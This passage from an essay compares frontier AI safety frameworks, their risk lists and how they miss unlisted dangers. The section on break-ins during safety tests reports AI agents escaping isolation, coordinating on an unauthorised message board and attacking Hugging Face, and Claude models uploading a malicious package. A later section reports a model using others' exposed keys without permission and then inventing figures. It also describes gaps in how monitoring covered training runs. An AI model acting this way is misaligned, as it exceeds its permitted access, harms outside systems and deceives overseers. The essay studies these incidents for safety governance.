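The promises are also conditional. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to carrying out the second list on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the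 pace of development. OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

A pass can still be weak evidence about unlisted dangers, because models tend to improve at many tasks together. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being powerful in general. Suppose also that a powerful model would stay below the biology threshold 20% of the time, and a weak one 95% of the time. If the model stays below the threshold, the chance that it is powerful falls to about 17%. An unlisted danger that only a powerful model could cause then becomes about a third as likely.

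But if other tests have already shown that the model is powerful, the biology result adds almost nothing. This is the case for OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI judges that GPT-6.2 Sol meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity but not even the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Someone who saw only the self-improvement result would have badly underestimated its ability to hack.

### Which dangers are on the lists

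The table compares the main lists as of late 2026. The threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage mentioned earlier comes from SB 53, a 2025 California law.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Google DeepMind | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Main list | Listed | Listed | Listed |
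| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research list | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Main list | Listed | Listed | Listed if no human meaningfully oversees the attack |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Removed in 2025 | Added in 2025 | Listed | Not listed |
| AI acting against its operators | Threshold for high-stakes settings | Research list | Listed | Listed as loss of control | Listed |
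| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Main list | Listed | Part of loss of control | Not listed |
| Dangers not named | Must explain how it chooses risks | Periodic review | A step for identifying risks | Duty to search for others | No duty |

SB 53 has the narrowest scope. The deaths or damage must come from a single incident, so the slow collapse that Kasirzadeh describes would not count, however many people it eventually harmed. Developers can list more dangers than the law requires.

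The EU code goes furthest towards covering unnamed dangers. Besides assessing the four named risks, developers who sign it must follow a structured process to look for others, including threats to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This is more useful than an "other" category because it requires developers to search. But the developer also judges the results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which came out in May 2026 and explains how the company meets the code and the California law, lists only the code's four risks. OpenAI may have searched carefully and found nothing else serious enough, but an outsider can't tell from the list.

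### Why categories come and go

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, treated persuasion as one of its main dangers, and the 2025 version dropped it. That version puts a danger on the main list only if it meets five criteria:

- Somebody can describe a plausible path from the AI's ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
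- The harm would not be possible with older tools.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could undo it.

OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as laws on labelling AI-made content. It said it would continue to ban political campaigning with its products and investigate influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that some specialists praised the revision's clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, objected to the revision.

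Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, answered that a problem can need a response from both society and the company. He also pointed to the old Critical threshold, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. He has the better argument about that extreme, because a system able to talk almost any soldier or laboratory worker into almost anything could plausibly cause thousands of deaths. OpenAI's case is stronger on ordinary propaganda, whose effects are hard to measure and usually reversible.

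A danger's absence from the list doesn't mean it is small, because even a severe danger fails the second criterion if nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI keeps a research list of abilities that could contribute to severe harm but aren't ready for thresholds. The company moved nuclear weapons there partly because the expertise is classified, so it can't fully study the danger by itself.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for persuasion. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced it in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, said the company's research on how AI manipulates people had made it possible. The same update paid more attention to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down. Google DeepMind has since added lower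 "tracked" levels to its *Frontier Safety Framework* to reveal less extreme risks earlier.

OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 put manipulation back on its published lists of dangers, but set no thresholds for it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring for misuse after release will work better than testing beforehand. So no model can pass or fail on manipulation under the framework, although the three dangers listed beside it do have levels.

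Anthropic has also revised its list. In 2024 it stopped using a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards, because it decided the level it had chosen wasn't dangerous enough to need them. In the same update, it added the threshold for AI research, partly because automated research could bring every other danger sooner. Anthropic says the policy covers the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage rules and other research address further concerns.

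### What a lower bound can do

Developers could in principle replace pass-or-fail thresholds with an estimate of the total risk, but Jackson and colleagues warn that such estimates are probably lower bounds. They report that there is no objective standard for how many scenarios an estimate must include. Even in cybersecurity, where specialists have catalogued attack methods for years, estimates cover only some of the possible scenarios. Coverage is worse for loss of control, which has no historical cases to draw on.

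Suppose an analyst lists three AI disasters with chances of 1%, 0.5% and 0.2% over ten years, about 1.7% in total. Screening DNA orders would cut the total by 0.5 points, and fitting manual controls at power stations would cut it by 0.2. Screening is better by 0.3 points whether unlisted disasters add 0.1% or 10%, because they add the same amount to the total under either option.

That reasoning fails if one remedy also works against the unlisted disasters. If those disasters add 2 percentage points of risk, and manual controls would prevent a fifth of them, the controls reduce the total risk by 0.6 points and screening reduces it by 0.5. A ranking based on a lower bound therefore tends to undervalue general precautions, which also protect against dangers that nobody listed.

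The analyst's 1.7% is a lower bound on the total risk, so it can show that the system is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough. If a regulator accepts a total risk of up to 2%, missing disasters that add 0.4% would put the total over the limit. If the limit were 1%, the system would already have failed, and no addition to the list could change that.

Showing that a system is safe enough requires an upper bound on its risk. The calculation that an atomic bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere came close to providing one, because the physicists assumed nearly the worst case. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for a general-purpose AI system.

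Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models and checking where they agree. Two models might give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard highest. This agreement would be reassuring if different people had built the models from different assumptions, but models that leave out the same scenarios can agree and both be wrong.

### Break-ins during safety tests

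In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Agents that should have been isolated got out and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

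Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

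Whether the existing lists covered these events depends on how precisely a list has to describe them. OpenAI's 2025 framework came close to describing them. It warned that a model good at hacking and able to act by itself for long periods might bypass the barriers around it, which could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Its research list included models that carry out cyberattacks without human direction, but the framework did not describe hundreds of agents cooperating to find out how a test worked.

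Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, but it had one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. That threshold covers sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, such as tampering with the training of a company's next models. The break-ins fell well short of that and of the harms that OpenAI's framework and the California law are meant to prevent, so both companies could fairly say that their lists were never meant to cover events of this size. The events still matter because an agent getting past its barriers to finish a task could also lead to much worse harm.

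The frameworks focused less on harm that could start during the test itself. Testers first measure a model, then the company decides whether it has crossed a threshold, and safeguards follow. OpenAI's framework also calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available tools, to measure what an attacker could get out of it. That is a sensible way to measure ability, but it means the most dangerous version of a model runs first, before its safeguards are settled.

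OpenAI's strictest rule requires safeguards during development for models that have reached the Critical threshold or that the company expects to reach it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the month after the break-in, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached that threshold.

Some lists did cover the problem broadly. Yampolskiy's grid has a row for systems that become dangerous before deployment, and the California law covers a model's development as well as its use. Other industries had also learned that safety checks can cause accidents. The worker who started the Browns Ferry fire was looking for air leaks, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test. But an engineer couldn't tell from a category as broad as Yampolskiy's that a test environment should be cut off from the internet.

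California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The warning in OpenAI's framework supports the claim that the company could have foreseen an escape, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the scale of the cooperation.

OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It had focused its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest activities, namely employees' use of its models and the largest training runs. METR later reported, in October, that when its researchers and others from Redwood Research began testing OpenAI's monitoring, the monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which models train by trial and error. That is difficult to reconcile with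 OpenAI's description of its priorities.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and extended monitoring to all tests in which its stronger models use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that frontier models now train without live internet access, and that teams of the company's strongest models regularly try to break out so that engineers can find the gaps.

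OpenAI also proposed to keep its Preparedness Framework and add to it, saying it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstated this as an admission that the rulebook was outdated and that OpenAI was rewriting all of it. The additions concern monitoring, isolation and evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which don't depend on a model having crossed a threshold for any particular danger.

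### Looking for what the lists miss

One remedy is to search for hazards without starting from a list of disasters. In the method that Wisakanto helped develop, assessors ask how a system's abilities, knowledge and surroundings combine, and what could go wrong because the system is good or bad at something. An assessor using this method on a cybersecurity test would have to consider strong hacking ability together with any route to the internet. That might have exposed the mistake in Anthropic's setup, if the assessor had checked the actual connection instead of relying on the description of the test as a simulation.

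Searches like this take time, and Jackson and colleagues report that the groups doing such work already lack resources. Assessors who share a background may also miss the same things. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company's regular risk reports to explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. An outside reviewer could then criticise that choice, though the policy guarantees a full outside review only in some cases.

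Incident reports can reveal routes to harm that no assessor imagined. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a new OpenAI scheme that lets any employee flag misaligned behaviour and ask the company to publish it. In one early report, a model searched for other people's exposed access keys and used them without permission to look up earnings figures. When that failed, it invented the figures. In another, models used a software repository as a message board, much as the agents in July had done. OpenAI cautioned that individual reports don't show how often such things happen.

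The company's technical staff decide what it publishes, so the scheme depends on their willingness to embarrass their employer. The California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. The break-ins would not meet that condition. Jackson and colleagues' workshop discussed two ways to get more reports. The law could protect people who disclose a danger in good faith before anyone has fixed it, and a neutral body could collect the reports. NASA does this for aviation because airlines were reluctant to share problems directly with their regulator.

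A framework can also explicitly allow for dangers that nobody has listed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, set up work on "unknown unknowns". In the 2025 version, OpenAI instead promises to review its categories periodically and when it learns something significant. The allowance could also be a number. If a regulator accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and the listed scenarios add up to 1 in 2,000, the developer would have to argue that everything else adds no more than another 1 in 2,000. Reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study used the same standard when they asked whether a missing accident could double the total. Even if the developer's argument were poor, critics could at least challenge it.

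The rate of past surprises could help set the size of the allowance, and safety frameworks already provide the dated lists needed to count them. Anthropic keeps its old versions online with a record of changes, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks carry dates and version numbers. Someone outside the companies could compare each new incident with the framework in force that day and record whether it was listed, listed only in general terms, or missing. Cases like the July break-in, where the framework described the ability but not the setting, would be difficult to classify, so the person counting would need to fix the rule for them in advance.
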